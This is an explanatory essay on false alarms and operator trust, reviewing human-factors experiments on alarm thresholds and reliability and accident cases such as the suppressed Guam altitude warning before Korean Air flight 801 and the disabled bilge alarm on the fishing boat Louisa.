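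Students relied on a green cue that was right 90% of the time when the red cue was right 95% of the time, but gave it no detectable weight when the red cue was right only 75% of the time. Raising the green cue's accuracy from 75% to 95% made no significant difference to compliance with the red cue, though with 15 students in each group the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Rice (2009) did find that each kind of error affected both responses when people searched aerial photographs for weapons. False alarms reduced compliance a lot and reliance somewhat, while misses reduced reliance a lot and compliance somewhat. Rice and Hunt (2009), in *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation*, compared four theories using a similar task and concluded that only one with several processes of trust could explain the behaviour. So Meyer's distinction is useful, because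 each kind of error mostly affects one response, but the two responses aren't independent. Apart from some earlier experiments with few errors and little statistical power, every experiment here that tested whether false alarms make people trust silence less found that they do.

One reason may be that people are especially afraid of missing something, so when a device seems unreliable for any reason, they lose trust in its all-clears first. Wiczorek and Meyer tested this in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications* (2016), where 72 students could give up 2 points to look at an image again. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so looking again was worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a mistake by more than 10 percentage points. The points were the same for everyone, but they told half of the students that they were screening for cancer and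 the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue.

With an aid prone to false alarms, the cancer screeners often looked again after both alarms and all-clears, while the tissue sorters seldom looked again after either. With an aid whose alarms and all-clears were equally accurate, both groups checked the all-clears more. Fear of misses explains this better than the noticeability of false alarms does, but some results did not match the predictions. In particular, the cancer story made little difference to students who had the other two aids.

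*Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* builds on the theory that operators treat several aids as a single entity, so one unreliable aid reduces their trust in the others nearby. If the theory is right, a bad alarm also causes some neglect of good ones.

### A display that worked better with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe's result seems to contradict all this. Student pilots did a tracking task that stood in for flying while watching a small traffic display, and clicked on any aircraft that was going to pass within 3 miles. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half were real conflicts. An alert for these conflicts made 20 errors per 80 aircraft in each of two experiments, with 10 misses and 10 false alarms in the first and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the second.

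The 12 pilots who had four false alarms for each miss did better at both tasks. Their d′ for conflicts was 3.38, compared with 1.89 for the 12 pilots in the first experiment, and their tracking error was about 11% lower. They could presumably go longer without checking the traffic display because the alarm missed fewer conflicts.

The pilots also showed weak signs of a cry-wolf effect. They responded about a second slower, but only when the tracking was easy or the alert had three levels instead of two. With the ordinary two-level alert, a separate analysis of response times suggested that compliance had risen. The large improvement in d′ is also hard to explain. The alert's d′ was only about 1.3 in the first experiment and 1.5 in the second, so most of the pilots' accuracy must have come from looking at the display. Wickens and Colcombe suggest that pilots who wait a little see the conflict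 develop and judge it more easily, but they acknowledge that this leaves much of the gain unexplained. The two experiments also used different pilots.

The conflict with Dixon and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Their alarm went off in 80% of safe trials, whereas the cockpit alert went off for fewer than half of the safe aircraft and had a PPV of about 70%. A moderate shift towards false alarms can therefore do more good than harm, while an extreme one can make the alarm worse than having none. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems for very rare events, where the PPV may be well below 50%.

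### How accurate an aid has to be

Wickens and Dixon reviewed earlier experiments in 2007 to estimate how accurate an aid must be before people do better with it than without it. Their estimate was about 70% of judgements correct. Wickens and Colcombe, who cite the same review, put the threshold at about 75%, which corresponds to a d′ of 1.35 when dangers and safe occasions are equally common. They add that people may keep depending on a less accurate aid even when they would do better to ignore it.

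This figure is a poor guide to alarms for rare dangers, because the share of correct judgements depends heavily on the base rate. The detector in the earlier example is right 99% of the time, though 91% of its alarms are false. A broken detector that never sounded would be right 99.9% of the time.

The figure also does not account for how well people do unaided. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, two of the aids were right about 81% of the time, well above both versions of the threshold, but they did not significantly help students who had already practised the task.

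*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, also by Wiczorek and Meyer, directly compared people's ability with that of their aid. In a simulated quality check, 80 students used the lengths of bars in a picture to judge whether products were faulty. Half of the products were. The students first worked alone and achieved an average d′ of 1.79. Then half of the students got a detector that was better than they were (d′ of 2.6) and half got a worse one (1.05). Within each group, some students were told after every decision whether they had been right.

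The d′ values are easier to compare as the share of decisions that somebody with no bias towards either answer would get right:

| | Worse detector | Better detector |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 81% | 81% |
| Detector alone | 70% | 90% |
| Together, without feedback | 79% | 84% |
| Together, with feedback | 79% | 89% |

Students with the better detector would have done best by always following it. Without feedback, they overruled it so often that they did not do significantly better than they had alone. Feedback brought them close to the detector's accuracy. Students with the worse detector followed it too much and did worse than they had alone, and feedback didn't help them.

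Psychologists had proposed that people decide whether to rely on themselves or a machine by weighing their trust in it against their confidence in themselves. The students' ratings gave this idea little support. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5 on average and their trust in the better detector at 3.4, although the detector was clearly superior. This could explain why they underused the better detector, but not why they followed the worse one, which they rated at only 2.5. Confidence did not predict students' behavior. Trust weakly predicted reliance (a correlation of 0.31) but did not predict compliance. Feedback improved students' use of the better detector without raising their trust in it.

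Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat the aid as a teammate, and so feel obliged to listen to it when it is weak and to contribute something of their own when it is strong. Their guess is based on research into how people take advice from each other, and the experiment did not test it.

Wiczorek and Meyer also write that students should have ignored the worse detector, which is true only if its mistakes overlapped with the students' own. If the mistakes were independent, an ideal student would have used the detector to settle close calls and been right about 84% of the time, compared with 81% alone. The same student could have reached about 92% with the better detector. If the mistakes were independent, then, the students were right to give the worse detector some weight but gave it too much.

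### The best threshold for a detector and a person together

Designers usually test a detector by itself and set the threshold that best balances misses and false alarms. In *Systems with Human Monitors* (1985), Robert Sorkin and David Woods used signal detection theory to analyse what happens when a person checks each alarm and makes the final decision. They showed that the best threshold for the detector alone is generally not the best one for the detector and person together. The number of alarms determines how much attention the person can give each one, and the person's checks change how much harm a false alarm does.

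The detector from the worked example can illustrate this. Suppose that it judges 100,000 occasions, of which 100 are dangerous, and that a miss is as bad as 5 needless responses. In one case the operator acts on every alarm. In another the operator checks every alarm first, always judges correctly, and spends a tenth of the effort of a needless response on each check. In the last case the operator has time to check only 200 alarms, picked at random:

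| False-positive rate | Misses | False alarms | Total cost if the operator acts on every alarm | Total cost if the operator checks every alarm | Dangers found with time for 200 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 999 | 1,004 | 115 | 18 |
| 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 130 | 49 | 94 |
| 0.03% | 12 | 27 | 87 | 72 | 88 |

(Costs are in units of one needless response.)

If nobody checks the alarms, the strictest setting is best. With quick and reliable checks, the middle setting is best, because a false alarm takes only a glance to dismiss, so the designer can accept more of them in exchange for fewer misses. The busy operator finds 94 dangers at the middle setting but only 18 at the lowest, even though the detector itself misses just one there.

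According to Wickens and Colcombe, Sorkin and Woods showed that a person with an alarm may outperform a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's own experiment did better with more false alarms, but they faced a new aircraft only every 10 seconds and had time to look at most of them. The effect of a lower alarm threshold depends on how busy the operator is, so testing the detector alone cannot measure that effect.

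Operators' other work also affects the alarm's accuracy, as Meyer and Bitan described in *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* (2002). Skilled operators notice trouble early and correct it before it becomes serious enough for the alarm to detect. This lowers the base rate of the problems the alarm is meant to detect, and therefore its PPV.

In the worked example, an average operator faces danger on 1 occasion in 1,000, and 9% of alarms are true. A more skilled operator who prevents nine out of ten of those dangers has a base rate of 1 in 10,000, so with the same detector and threshold, only about 1% of alarms are true. A higher threshold would suit the more skilled operator better, but if a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, even the best threshold would raise the share of true alarms to only about 4%.

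So the operators who complain most about an alarm may be the best at their jobs, and their complaints may be accurate. Nor does a lower PPV in one control room than in another show that the first has a worse detector. But skilled operators are not necessarily safe in ignoring the alarm, because the dangers that still set it off are the ones they failed to prevent.

### Alarms with more than one level

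A *likelihood alarm* has two or more warning levels, such as amber for possible danger and red for probable danger, so that an operator can respond to strong warnings without treating weak ones the same way.

In principle this is a large improvement. If the detector in the worked example shows amber above its original threshold and red above the stricter one, its 1,098 alarms split into 194 red ones, of which 48% are true, and 904 amber ones, of which about 1 in 180 is true. An operator who at first answers only the red alarms handles less than a fifth of the total and still catches 94 of the 100 dangers. The operator can check the amber ones when there is time.

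The experiments have been less encouraging. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested alarms that indicate likelihood in 1988. According to Wickens and Colcombe, these did not improve participants' tracking, which was the main task. When the tracking was difficult, though, participants did better at the task that the alarm supported. St. John and Manes found in 2002 that likelihood information made people more accurate at a visual search, but the search was their only task. In 2017, Fletcher and colleagues added rings to a simulated sonar display to indicate how likely each return was to be a target, but the rings did not improve people's ability to tell targets from noise.

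The pilots in Wickens and Colcombe's experiments got no general benefit from a three-level alert. In the first experiment, their tracking was about 7% worse with it than with a two-level alert. When tracking was difficult, they also responded more slowly to conflicts.

The three-level alert had little chance to help in that test, however, because its top level was hardly more trustworthy than the ordinary alert. The top level was true 81% of the time in the first experiment, compared with 78% for the ordinary alert, and 71% of the time in the second, almost the same as the ordinary alert. The pilots also had to interpret an additional signal. A likelihood alarm should help most when its levels differ greatly in PPV, as they do in the worked example. None of these results shows how people would use one for a rare danger.

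In *Not all information is equal*, Du, Huang and Yang (2019) conclude from several experiments that operators generally trust and follow stronger warnings more than weaker ones.

### Telling people how often the alarm is right

Du and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, giving people accurate figures about an ordinary alarm. Sixty students kept a simulated swarm of drones steady while using a detector to help them look for a person in the drones' photographs. They could see only one task at a time. A person (the threat) was present in 30% of trials, and each student used two detectors, one right 74% of the time and the other 90%. One group saw the hit rate and the share of safe trials in which the detector stayed silent. Another saw the PPV and NPV, and the third saw only the overall share of correct judgements.

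The figures made the most difference when the detector was silent. With the less accurate detector, students left the photographs unchecked after 84% of silences if they saw the PPV and the NPV, 47% if they saw the overall figure and 38% if they saw the hit rate. Since 92% of these silences were correct, much of the extra checking was unnecessary. Students who saw the hit rate kept the drones less steady and earned about 10 points per trial, compared with 11 for those who saw the PPV and the NPV.

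The figures made no significant difference to compliance or to how well students found threats. Du and colleagues judge reliance by how close it came to the NPV, so if 92% of silences are correct, they treat leaving 92% unchecked as ideal. This is probability matching, whereas under the decision rule, a silence that isn't worth checking once is never worth checking. The practical advice doesn't depend on their standard, since the scores alone show that hit rates, which developers usually have available, were the least useful figures to display.

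### Letting users set the threshold

Switching an alarm off has the same effect as setting its threshold so high that it never sounds. An adjustable threshold would give an annoyed operator a less drastic option, and could also let operators match the alarm to their skill and workload. Lehto, Papastavrou and Giffen tested adjustable thresholds in 1998. People who adjusted the threshold themselves did nearly as well as people whose threshold was automatically set to the best level, even though those adjusting it themselves moved it in the wrong direction about 30% of the time.

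Botzer, Meyer and colleagues examined how people choose alarm thresholds in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* (2010). They told 72 engineering students how common faulty products were and how many points they would lose for each kind of error. The students set the alarm's threshold, used the alarm to decide whether to make each of ten products, and could then change the threshold. Some students saw the PPV and NPV of each possible setting, others saw the hit rate and the false-positive rate, and the rest saw neither pair.

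Students who saw the PPV and the NPV lost 8.7 points per product on average, compared with 9.9 for those who saw the hit rate and 11.8 for those who saw neither. The PPV and NPV group also came close to the best adjustment when faults became rarer or more common. In a second experiment with 57 students, the three groups ranked in the same order.

Students gave too little weight to the costs of errors, whichever display they used. When a false alarm changed from less than half as costly as a miss to more than twice as costly, they raised the threshold only about a quarter as far as they should have. Many said they aimed for about 95% certainty in one kind of answer and about 85% in the other. Botzer and colleagues found that this rule fitted the chosen settings well. The rule doesn't take costs into account, which explains why they made so little difference.

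The rule would be dangerous if the threat were rare. An operator who adjusted the detector in the worked example until 95% of its alarms were true would miss nearly a quarter of all dangers, but the display would still show an NPV of 99.98%. Even an alarm that never sounded would have an NPV of 99.9%, so the operator could hardly tell from the NPV that the threshold was too high. The students in these experiments found out after every decision whether they had been wrong, whereas an operator who raises the threshold of a real alarm gets fewer alarms immediately but may not see the first miss for years.

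## Air traffic control: a warning switched off and another still heeded

The Minimum Safe Altitude Warning (MSAW) alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too close to the ground. On Guam, an American island in the western Pacific, aviation officials in effect raised its threshold until it almost never sounded. They had no obvious reason to regret this until an airliner hit a hill two and a half years later. American controllers also have a *conflict alert*, which warns that two aircraft are about to come too close to each other. These alerts are often false too, but the best study of them found that controllers still responded to the true ones.

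### What the altitude warning does

MSAW grew out of a crash near Miami in December 1972. A controller noticed that the radar display showed an Eastern Air Lines jet at only 900 feet and asked the crew how they were getting on. Their reply was reassuring, and he knew the display sometimes gave wrong readings for a few sweeps, so he assumed the aircraft was safe. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the board then asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, to develop ways for controllers to help in such cases, and the FAA began adding MSAW to its radar software in 1977.

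The software compares the altitude reported by an aircraft's transponder with a stored minimum for the ground below. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2006) describes the version that controllers use near airports. This version divides the terrain into squares two nautical miles wide, each with its own minimum altitude. An alert starts if an aircraft is within 500 feet of that minimum, or if the software predicts that it will come within 300 feet of it in the next 30 seconds. The letters "LA", for low altitude, flash beside the aircraft on the radar screen until the danger is over, and a tone sounds, usually for five seconds. A controller then has to warn the pilots by radio.

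Every landing aircraft has to approach the ground, so different rules apply near a runway. The type of software installed on Guam can define a slope under the normal descent path and issue an alert when an aircraft drops below it or seems about to.

These rules cause nuisance alarms where aircraft properly fly low over high ground. One square can contain both a hill and a valley, but it has only one minimum altitude. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025) point out in *Signal Design Handbook* that the software also projects a steep descent forwards in a straight line, even when the pilot plans to level off at a safe height. Pilots who can see the runway often fly lower than they would on instruments. Controllers told the NTSB that at some airports the terrain and the landing procedure together set off alerts for aircraft that were following the procedure exactly.

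Guam's airport seems a likely place for nuisance alarms because aircraft landing from the south-west pass over Nimitz Hill, about three miles short of the runway. The procedure in 1997 let them cross a radio beacon on the hill at 1,440 feet, less than 800 feet above the point where the airliner hit the hill. But the FAA could not tell investigators exactly why it had changed Guam's settings, so the hill is only a probable source of the nuisance alarms.

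### A temporary change

MSAW on Guam originally covered the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar. In March 1993, staff there prepared new settings that suppressed every alert within 54 miles, leaving a ring one mile wide. This was 3.6% of the original area, and none of it was over the island. According to the NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), staff on Guam, the FAA's regional office and its technical centre had reportedly agreed to use these settings only until someone found a better solution to the nuisance alarms. Investigators found no record of the agreement.

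The FAA already knew that suppressing alerts was risky. In 1989 an airliner struck power cables near Kansas City, in an area where the MSAW settings blocked alerts to reduce false ones. The NTSB asked the FAA to keep such areas as small as possible, and by October 1993 the FAA had changed its guidance accordingly. The NTSB said it was satisfied on 28 January 1994. That month, the FAA's technical centre sent Guam the software that suppressed nearly all alerts there.

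The software went live in February 1995, and the FAA missed several chances to reverse the change. In July 1995 its evaluators reported that Guam's MSAW was inhibited. Because the FAA had no established policy on how MSAW should operate, the evaluators listed this as an "informational" item, which required no action. They also mentioned a notice to pilots about the inhibition, which investigators never found. FAA records list Guam among the facilities checked that month in a national review of MSAW settings. A new version of the software, with the same ring, went live in April 1996. A second evaluation in April 1997 did not mention the inhibition.

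After a fatal crash in Maryland, where an investigator found heavy paper taped over the only MSAW speaker in the radar room, the FAA ordered nationwide briefings on how to respond to MSAW alerts. It briefed Guam's staff on 18 July 1997, 19 days before the next crash, even though it had almost completely disabled the alarm there.

Nobody seems to have decided to leave Guam without a warning for years, but while the alarm was suppressed, people had no reason to complain about it.

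### Korean Air flight 801

In the early hours of 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 from Seoul approached Guam in rain with 254 people on board. Pilots normally follow a radio beam called the glideslope down to the runway, but technicians had taken Guam's out of service for rebuilding. The crew therefore had to descend in steps, staying above 2,000 feet until they passed a radio marker, and then above 1,440 feet until they reached the beacon on Nimitz Hill. After that they could go down to 560 feet, but no lower unless they could see the runway.

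The captain had said during the flight that he was sleepy. He became preoccupied with whether the glideslope was working and descended through the first two limits too early. The aircraft's own ground proximity alarm called out its height several times, and nine seconds before impact it gave a "sink rate" alert, which the first officer dismissed as acceptable. About three seconds later he called for the captain to abandon the landing, but the captain reacted too late. The aircraft hit the hill at about 1:42 a.m., and 228 people died.

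An approach controller had told the crew to switch to the tower's radio frequency about 100 seconds earlier. The tower had no usable radar, so the approach controller was still supposed to watch the flight on his screen, but he did not. A cruder version of MSAW in the long-range radar software was still working. Its silent alert began flashing six seconds before impact and continued for at least 23 seconds afterwards. The controller did not realise anything was wrong until the tower asked about the flight roughly eight minutes later.

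After the crash, FAA technicians and NTSB investigators simulated the flight with MSAW's original settings. The letters would have flashed and the tone would have sounded in the approach control room at 1:41:22, 64 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that this was enough time for the approach controller to tell the tower, the tower to tell the crew and the crew to avoid the hill.

The recorded times support that conclusion, but the controllers would have had less than 64 seconds to pass on the warning. The approach controller was on the telephone to another facility until 1:41:30. The NTSB calculated that the aircraft would probably have cleared the hill by about 450 feet if the crew had started to climb 12 seconds before impact. If the controller had finished his call first, he and the tower would have had 44 seconds to warn the crew.

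The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the captain's failure to brief the crew adequately and fly the approach properly, and the first officer's and flight engineer's failure to monitor him effectively. The captain's fatigue and Korean Air's inadequate training contributed to those failures. The board listed the FAA's intentional inhibition of MSAW and its failure to manage the system adequately as contributing factors in the accident. It also called the approach controller's performance substandard but left that out of its statement of the cause.

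The FAA's *Korean Airlines Flight 801, HL7468*, a later summary for aviation professionals, is less critical of the agency. It replaces "intentional" with the explanation that the FAA had inhibited the system "due to reliability concerns", and it omits the criticism of the FAA's management from the probable cause.

### A setting between flooded and off

The FAA restored MSAW to full coverage on 23 August 1997, after adjusting its settings to reduce false alarms. Guam's staff had been waiting for a better solution since 1993, but once the matter became urgent, the fix took 17 days. Controllers then had about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes, and the FAA was still working to reduce them. The investigators don't say how many there were before the change, so how much the new settings helped is unclear. But the result shows that Guam could have had a working alarm without an overwhelming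 number of nuisance alarms.

The FAA found similar problems elsewhere when it checked its MSAW installations after the crash. The one at Aspen, Colorado, was out of service because the mountains caused so many false alerts, though the FAA had told pilots it was off. Test flights at Florence, South Carolina, revealed an area where alerts were suppressed without the FAA's knowledge. At three more facilities, staff had entered heights above the ground where the software expected heights above sea level, which set the alarm hundreds of feet too low at two of them.

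Raising the threshold to prevent nuisance alarms can also delay a warning until it is too late to use. In November 2004 a business jet descended too low in bad weather at Houston. The controller responded promptly to the alert, but it had started only 11.5 seconds before the aircraft hit a light pole. FAA staff explained that they had set MSAW not to react to aircraft that routinely flew low on visual approaches, and the software could not apply a different setting to aircraft landing on instruments. The NTSB recommended changing the software. Information about the type of approach would raise d′, which would let designers reduce nuisance alarms and lengthen warnings at the same time.

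Controllers at Guam had the alarm back by 17 December 2002, when a Philippine Airlines Airbus A330 descended too early while approaching the same runway, again without the glideslope, and struck power lines on top of Nimitz Hill. The aircraft's own alarm had prompted the crew to climb, and they missed the houses and the ground by about 30 feet. MSAW had also worked, flashing letters in the approach control room for 75 seconds and sounding a five-second tone. The new settings evidently still allowed an early warning.

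Neither controller acted on the alert. The approach controller heard the tone but wrongly believed it would sound again if the danger continued, and she told investigators that MSAW alerts "go off all the time". The tower controller did not remember seeing or hearing an alert. The tower's tone sounded only when the aircraft was within five miles of the airport, at about the time the crew reported they were abandoning the landing.

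This incident weakens the case that a working alarm would have saved flight 801. The NTSB was probably right that 64 seconds was long enough, but five years later controllers did not call the pilots despite 75 seconds of warning about the same hill. The nuisance alarms may not be entirely to blame, because the approach controller's mistake about the tone also came from a fault in the design or the training.

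If Guam continued to have 18 nuisance alarms a day, its controllers dealt with about 35,000 between the restoration and that night. If each took ten seconds to check, they would have taken about 97 hours over more than five years. That is very little work for one warning that saves an airliner, so by the decision rule the controllers should have checked every alert. But an individual controller could work on Guam for years without seeing an alert that mattered.

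### Conflict alerts in ordinary traffic

The Airbus incident was one of 11 accidents, most of them fatal, that led the NTSB to question MSAW and conflict alerts in 2006. In February of that year, two light aircraft collided near San Diego after a conflict alert had flashed for about 40 seconds. Three controllers said they had neither seen nor heard it, although the tone is audible in the background of a recorded radio call from one of their positions. When asked why they missed such warnings, controllers repeatedly mentioned the number of nuisance alarms. The NTSB thought these controllers were otherwise conscientious and attentive.

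Accident files leave out the cases in which a controller responded and nothing happened, so they can't show how often controllers miss true alerts. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) studied ordinary traffic, using radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five American centres. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how quickly it did, and whether the two aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

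The alerts were false 47% of the time. A journal version of the study, published the same year, reports 495 alerts, 45% of them false. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% at one centre to 58% at another. If false alerts made controllers less responsive, controllers at the centres with more of them should have missed more true alerts or answered them later. Wickens and colleagues found no sign of either, and aircraft did not come too close together more often at those centres.

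Their explanation is that controllers often act before the alert starts. Keeping aircraft apart is a controller's main job, so they are already watching the traffic and know what instructions they have just given. They don't take silence to mean that all is well. They can also check an alert by glancing at a screen they are already using, and easy checking nearly removed the cry-wolf effect in the chemical plant experiments too.

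This might explain why controllers did better with conflict alerts than with MSAW on Guam. Both approach controllers there had passed the flight to the tower and turned to other work, so the alarm concerned an aircraft they were no longer thinking about. This explanation is only a guess, though, and the collision near San Diego shows that controllers can miss conflict alerts too. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin also report that controllers often consider MSAW more urgent than conflict alerts and may respond to it faster.

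### How many alerts are useful

The FAA's own researchers confirmed that controllers often act first. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, matched 607 conflict alerts and 178 MSAW alerts with recordings of what controllers said. When controllers responded to a situation at all, they did so before the alert in 67% of conflict cases and 68% of MSAW cases. Assuming that these shares were the same in all facilities, the alerts divide up like this:

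| Type of alert | No response | Response before the alert | Response after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert, en route | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Conflict alert, near airports | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| MSAW, en route | 91% | 6% | 3% |
| MSAW, near airports | 61% | 27% | 12% |

Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81–87% of conflict alerts and 87–97% of MSAW alerts were nuisance alarms. Adding the first two columns of figures gives almost exactly these ranges, so the researchers apparently counted an alert as useful only if a controller responded after it. A year later, they gave lower estimates in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), which called only the alerts in the "no response" column unnecessary.

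Both sets of estimates are much higher than the share of false alerts that Wickens and colleagues found, at least for en-route conflict alerts, because they measure different things. An alert is true if two aircraft are on course to come too close, but it adds nothing if the controller has already told one of them to turn. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin note that controllers still have no way to tell the software that they have dealt with a problem, so it cannot hold back the alert. Their handbook, which the FAA funded, still quotes the 2008 figures, so the best American estimates are nearly two decades old.

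The estimates are also partly circular. If a controller ignored a true alert because there had been too many false ones, the alert would be recorded as "no response" and counted as a nuisance. Allendoerfer and colleagues partly answer this by noting that none of the unanswered alerts ended in an official error, such as aircraft coming closer than the rules allow. They also point out that about a third of the conflict alerts were so short that the danger must have been passing already. But at least 375 alerts in their sample had no response, and even with no errors among that many, the true error rate could be as high as about 1 in 125, so the sample is far too small to show that ignoring alerts is safe.

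### Could the study have detected a cry-wolf effect?

Wickens and colleagues found no cry-wolf effect, which is encouraging, but their design would have detected only a large one. They compared only five centres, and with five data points, a correlation between the share of false alerts and the share of true alerts missed has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

Comparing individual alerts is only slightly more sensitive. About 270 of the alerts in the journal version were true. Suppose that half of them came from centres with few false alerts, where controllers missed 10% of the true ones. The study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if controllers in the other centres missed at least about 22%. An increase from 10% to 15% would matter a great deal for safety, but the study would probably not have detected it.

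Early action by controllers reduces the useful sample further. If they respond before the alert in two-thirds of cases, as in the FAA's data, false alerts can't have delayed those responses. That would leave at most about 90 true alerts, or 18 per centre, for measuring a delay. The FAA's data may not be independent evidence that controllers respond early, because Wickens commented on that analysis and both studies used five en-route centres.

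Differences between centres may also have hidden an effect of false alerts. Meyer and Bitan argue that better operators receive worse warnings, so the centres with the most false alerts may also have had the most skilled controllers, whose skill could have offset any loss of trust in the alert. At least 28% of alerts were false at every centre, so the study can't show how controllers would respond to an alert they had good reason to trust. If false alerts had slowed controllers equally everywhere, comparing centres would not reveal it.

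The PPV was also fairly high for a rare danger, at 42% to 72%. So the result fits the laboratory experiments in which people could check alarms, but it is weak evidence about MSAW on Guam, where a controller might see thousands of nuisance alarms for each airliner in real danger.

### An alert that was almost always false

The conflict alert in the upper airspace of part of West Africa has a far lower PPV. Diack, Blundell and Li, in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, a 2024 paper from Cranfield University, reviewed all 315 conflict alerts that the system logged between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers judged 313 of them false, or 99.4%. (The paper gives the rate as 99.99%, which must be a slip.)

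Most of the false alerts came from errors in the data. The system combines radar with positions that aircraft broadcast, and when it failed to match the two, it treated one aircraft as two. In 229 cases, an alert went off because an aircraft appeared to conflict with its own duplicate. Another 29 alerts involved two false positions and no real aircraft. Only 57 involved two real aircraft, and 55 of those pairs were far enough apart. Diack and colleagues trace these 55 mainly to controllers who closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, probably to reduce the number of flights they had to manage.

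A higher threshold would not have helped with the duplicates, because an aircraft and its duplicate are about as close as two aircraft can be. Correcting how the system matches positions would have removed 258 of the 315 alerts without missing any real conflict. Even then, only 2 of the remaining 57 would have been true, a PPV of 3.5%, so the controllers would also have had to stop closing flight records early.

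Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers about the false alerts. Nineteen said the alerts increased their workload, and ten said they reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed the alert before acknowledging it, while the other seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many. Yet the system produced only about one alert a day for the whole airspace, so the low PPV probably bothered them more than the number of alerts did.

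No incident occurred during those 11 months. Diack and colleagues suggest that the controllers anticipated conflicts, as the American controllers did, helped by other alerts that predict them further ahead and more accurately. But two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers would respond to the next one. At that rate, each of the 26 controllers would see a true alert about once every 12 years on average.

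## Alarms silenced at sea while crews slept

The staff who suppressed the altitude warning on Guam were not aboard flight 801, but crews at sea have silenced alarms that protected their own lives. These alarms must be loud enough to wake a sleeping crew, so false alarms wake them too.

### The *Louisa*

The *Louisa* was a 15-metre steel boat that fished for crabs, lobsters and prawns off western Scotland with baited traps. It sank at anchor early on 9 April 2016, and three of the four men aboard died. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) raised the wreck, tested the hull and pipes, and found no leak.

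The boat had float switches in the bilge wells, the low points of the hold and engine room where water collects. If water lifted either switch, an alarm panel in the wheelhouse sounded and lit up. After a failed pipe flooded the engine room, the owners added a sounder in the crew's cabin so that they would hear the alarm when nobody was in the wheelhouse.

According to the MAIB's *Report on the investigation of the foundering of the fishing vessel Louisa* (2017), small amounts of meltwater from the refrigerated bait lockers routinely ran into the hold's bilge well and set off the alarm when the boat rolled. Because these nuisance alarms regularly disturbed them, the skipper and crew disabled the sounder in their cabin. The MAIB's chief inspector described the sounder as "disconnected". The report doesn't specify who disabled it or when.

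By the evening of 8 April the crew had been working about 20 hours a day for four days. The skipper decided they were too tired to continue safely and anchored at about 10:30 p.m., about 200 metres off the uninhabited island of Mingulay. They hosed down the deck, ate a meal and went to bed. The MAIB concluded that they had probably left the deck wash pump running. Its loose hose probably became wedged between bait boxes and sprayed water against the open hatch cover, and the water fell into the hold.

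The pump could deliver 35 tonnes of water an hour. In the MAIB's computer model, 35 tonnes in the hold pushed the bow well down and left the boat with almost no stability, so at worst the flooding took about an hour to become critical. The float switch was at the bottom of the hold and should have risen near the start, so a working sounder could have given the crew most of that hour. They may have had longer, because a satellite detected the distress beacon at 2:32 a.m., four hours after the boat anchored. Either the flooding began late or the water came in more slowly than the pump's full rate.

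Instead, the men woke when the boat was already sinking by the bow. They got out on deck, set off the beacon and put on lifejackets, but then several other safeguards failed:

- The liferaft did not inflate because its gas cylinder was empty. A contractor had failed to refill it in 2011, and the raft was a year overdue for its annual service.
- The lifejackets did not keep the men's faces out of the water. Rescuers found all three victims face down, and in later tests the same model failed to meet the required standard.
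- Coastguard staff and the centre that receives satellite alerts misunderstood each other's terms for how precisely they knew the beacon's position. The MAIB put the avoidable delay in launching the lifeboat at up to 49 minutes.

The only survivor swam ashore. The MAIB listed the disabled sounder among the issues that directly contributed to the accident, and thought more of the crew might have survived with better lifejackets or a faster rescue. None of its five recommendations mentions the bilge alarm.

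The crew had better options than disabling the sounder. Water sloshing in a rolling boat lifts a float switch only briefly, while flooding keeps it up, so requiring the switch to stay up for a full minute before the alarm sounded would probably have prevented many of the false alarms from meltwater. At the pump's full rate, that delay would have let in only about 0.6 tonnes of water. The crew could also have turned the sounder back on at anchor. There was hardly any wind that night and the sea was slight, so the boat probably rolled too little for false alarms to disturb their sleep. An alarm would also have been much more likely than usual to be real.

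### What a night's sleep is worth

The rule for when to answer an alarm can also help a crew decide whether to keep one on where they sleep. Suppose the sounder gives one false alarm a night, each man loses half an hour's sleep to it, and a real flood happens once in 2,000 nights, or about eight years of fishing. Only about 1 alarm in 2,000 is real. The sounder is worth keeping on if a flood without it would do a man more harm than 2,000 false alarms, which add up to 1,000 hours of lost sleep.

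Death is far worse than that. A 30-year-old who expects to live another 40 years has about 230,000 waking hours left, which is equivalent to 460,000 false alarms. But he loses those years only if a working sounder would have saved him, so the answer depends on how often he thinks it would:

| Share of floods in which the sounder would save his life | Expected loss per flood if it is off, in false alarms | Worth keeping on? |
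|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 230,000 | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 4,600 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 460 | No |

The break-even point is about 1 in 230. To justify disabling the sounder, he would have to be almost certain that he would wake in time anyway, or that the liferaft would save him.

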